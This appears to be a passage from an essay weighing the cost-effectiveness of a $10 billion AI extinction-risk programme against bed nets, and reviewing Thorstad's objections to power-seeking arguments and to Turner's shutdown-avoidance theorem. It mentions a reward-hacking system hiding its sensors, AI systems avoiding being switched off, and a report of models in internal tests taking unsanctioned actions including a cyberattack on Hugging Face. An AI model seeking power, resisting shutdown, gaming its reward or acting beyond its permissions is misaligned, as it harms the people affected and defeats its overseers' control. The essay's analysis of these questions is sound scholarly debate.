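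Suppose that a $10 billion programme would remove a hundredth of the risk, however large the risk is, and that eight billion people are alive. The table shows what the programme would achieve if only those people's lives counted.

| Chance of extinction without the programme | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | $1,250 |
| 1% | 800,000 | $12,500 |
| 0.1% | 80,000 | $125,000 |
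| 0.001% | 800 | $12.5 million |

At Hubinger's figure, the programme saves lives at a quarter of the cost per life of bed nets. Ana, who counts only the living, would put it near the top of her list. If the chance of extinction were 0.001%, she would rather spend the money on almost any decent health programme. If protecting teenagers from dangerous chatbots cost $1 million per death prevented, it would be a better use of her money than the programme whenever the chance of extinction was below about one in 8,000 (0.0125%). Ben also counts 10<sup>16</sup> future people, so he would fund the programme even at 0.001%, because by his count it would still save lives for about $10 each.

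The assumption that the programme removes a fixed fraction of the risk may be too generous for the high risk estimates at the top of the table. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. If the risk is high because nobody knows how to reduce it, $10 billion might remove only a thousandth of it. Each life saved would then cost $12,500 even at a 10% risk, and bed nets would save more lives per dollar.

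Sceptics doubt that the risk is so high in the first place. One of the main arguments for a high estimate is that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, because power is useful for nearly any goal, and that some of them would disempower humanity in the process. In a paper from June 2026, Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

1. Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
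2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

The argument depends on the third claim, but its defenders mostly support the first. Thorstad points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

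Defenders reply that AI systems often learn the wrong goals. One system was supposed to keep tomatoes watered but was rewarded when few of them looked dry, so it put a bucket over its head. Thorstad thinks such examples depend on very simple systems. When he asked GPT-4o, which was not the best model available, whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

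Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, it states that most ways of shuffling an agent's values among the possible outcomes favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding being switched off. Thorstad replies that most ways of shuffling his own values would have him rob old ladies, but this doesn't mean that he nearly became a robber. Neither his upbringing nor an AI system's training assigns values at random.

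He brings out the problem with a trick, replacing the single "switched off" state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. The theorem now predicts that the agent will tend to enter this network. If that prediction is good, there is an easy way to make AI safe. But if a sophisticated agent would see through the trick, we can learn little about what it will do by counting its options.

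These are strong objections to the theorem as a forecast. The evidence from GPT-4o is much weaker, because a model can explain why something is wrong and still do it. Nolan reports that models in internal tests at Anthropic and OpenAI took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. Those actions still fall far short of seeking control of the world, so the third claim remains unproven. But refuting an argument for a high probability does not show that the probability is low. People might also use AI to build a biological weapon, even if the AI has no goals of its own.

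Thorstad concludes, with suitable modesty, that doubts about these threats may make it relatively more attractive to work on other causes. He mentions the choice between immediate and distant harms from AI as one of the things at stake. Someone who finds Hubinger and the sceptics equally credible will still find the programme a better buy than bed nets, because an even split between 10% and 0.001% averages about 5%, at which the programme saves a life for roughly $2,500. Bed nets would become the better buy only if Ana gave Hubinger's figure less than a quarter of her credence.

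Developers' obligations depend less on probability. A product with even a 0.001% chance of killing everyone would kill 80,000 people in expectation, and few governments would knowingly license a consumer product with that risk. A chatbot company owes its teenage users the same care whichever figure in the table is correct.
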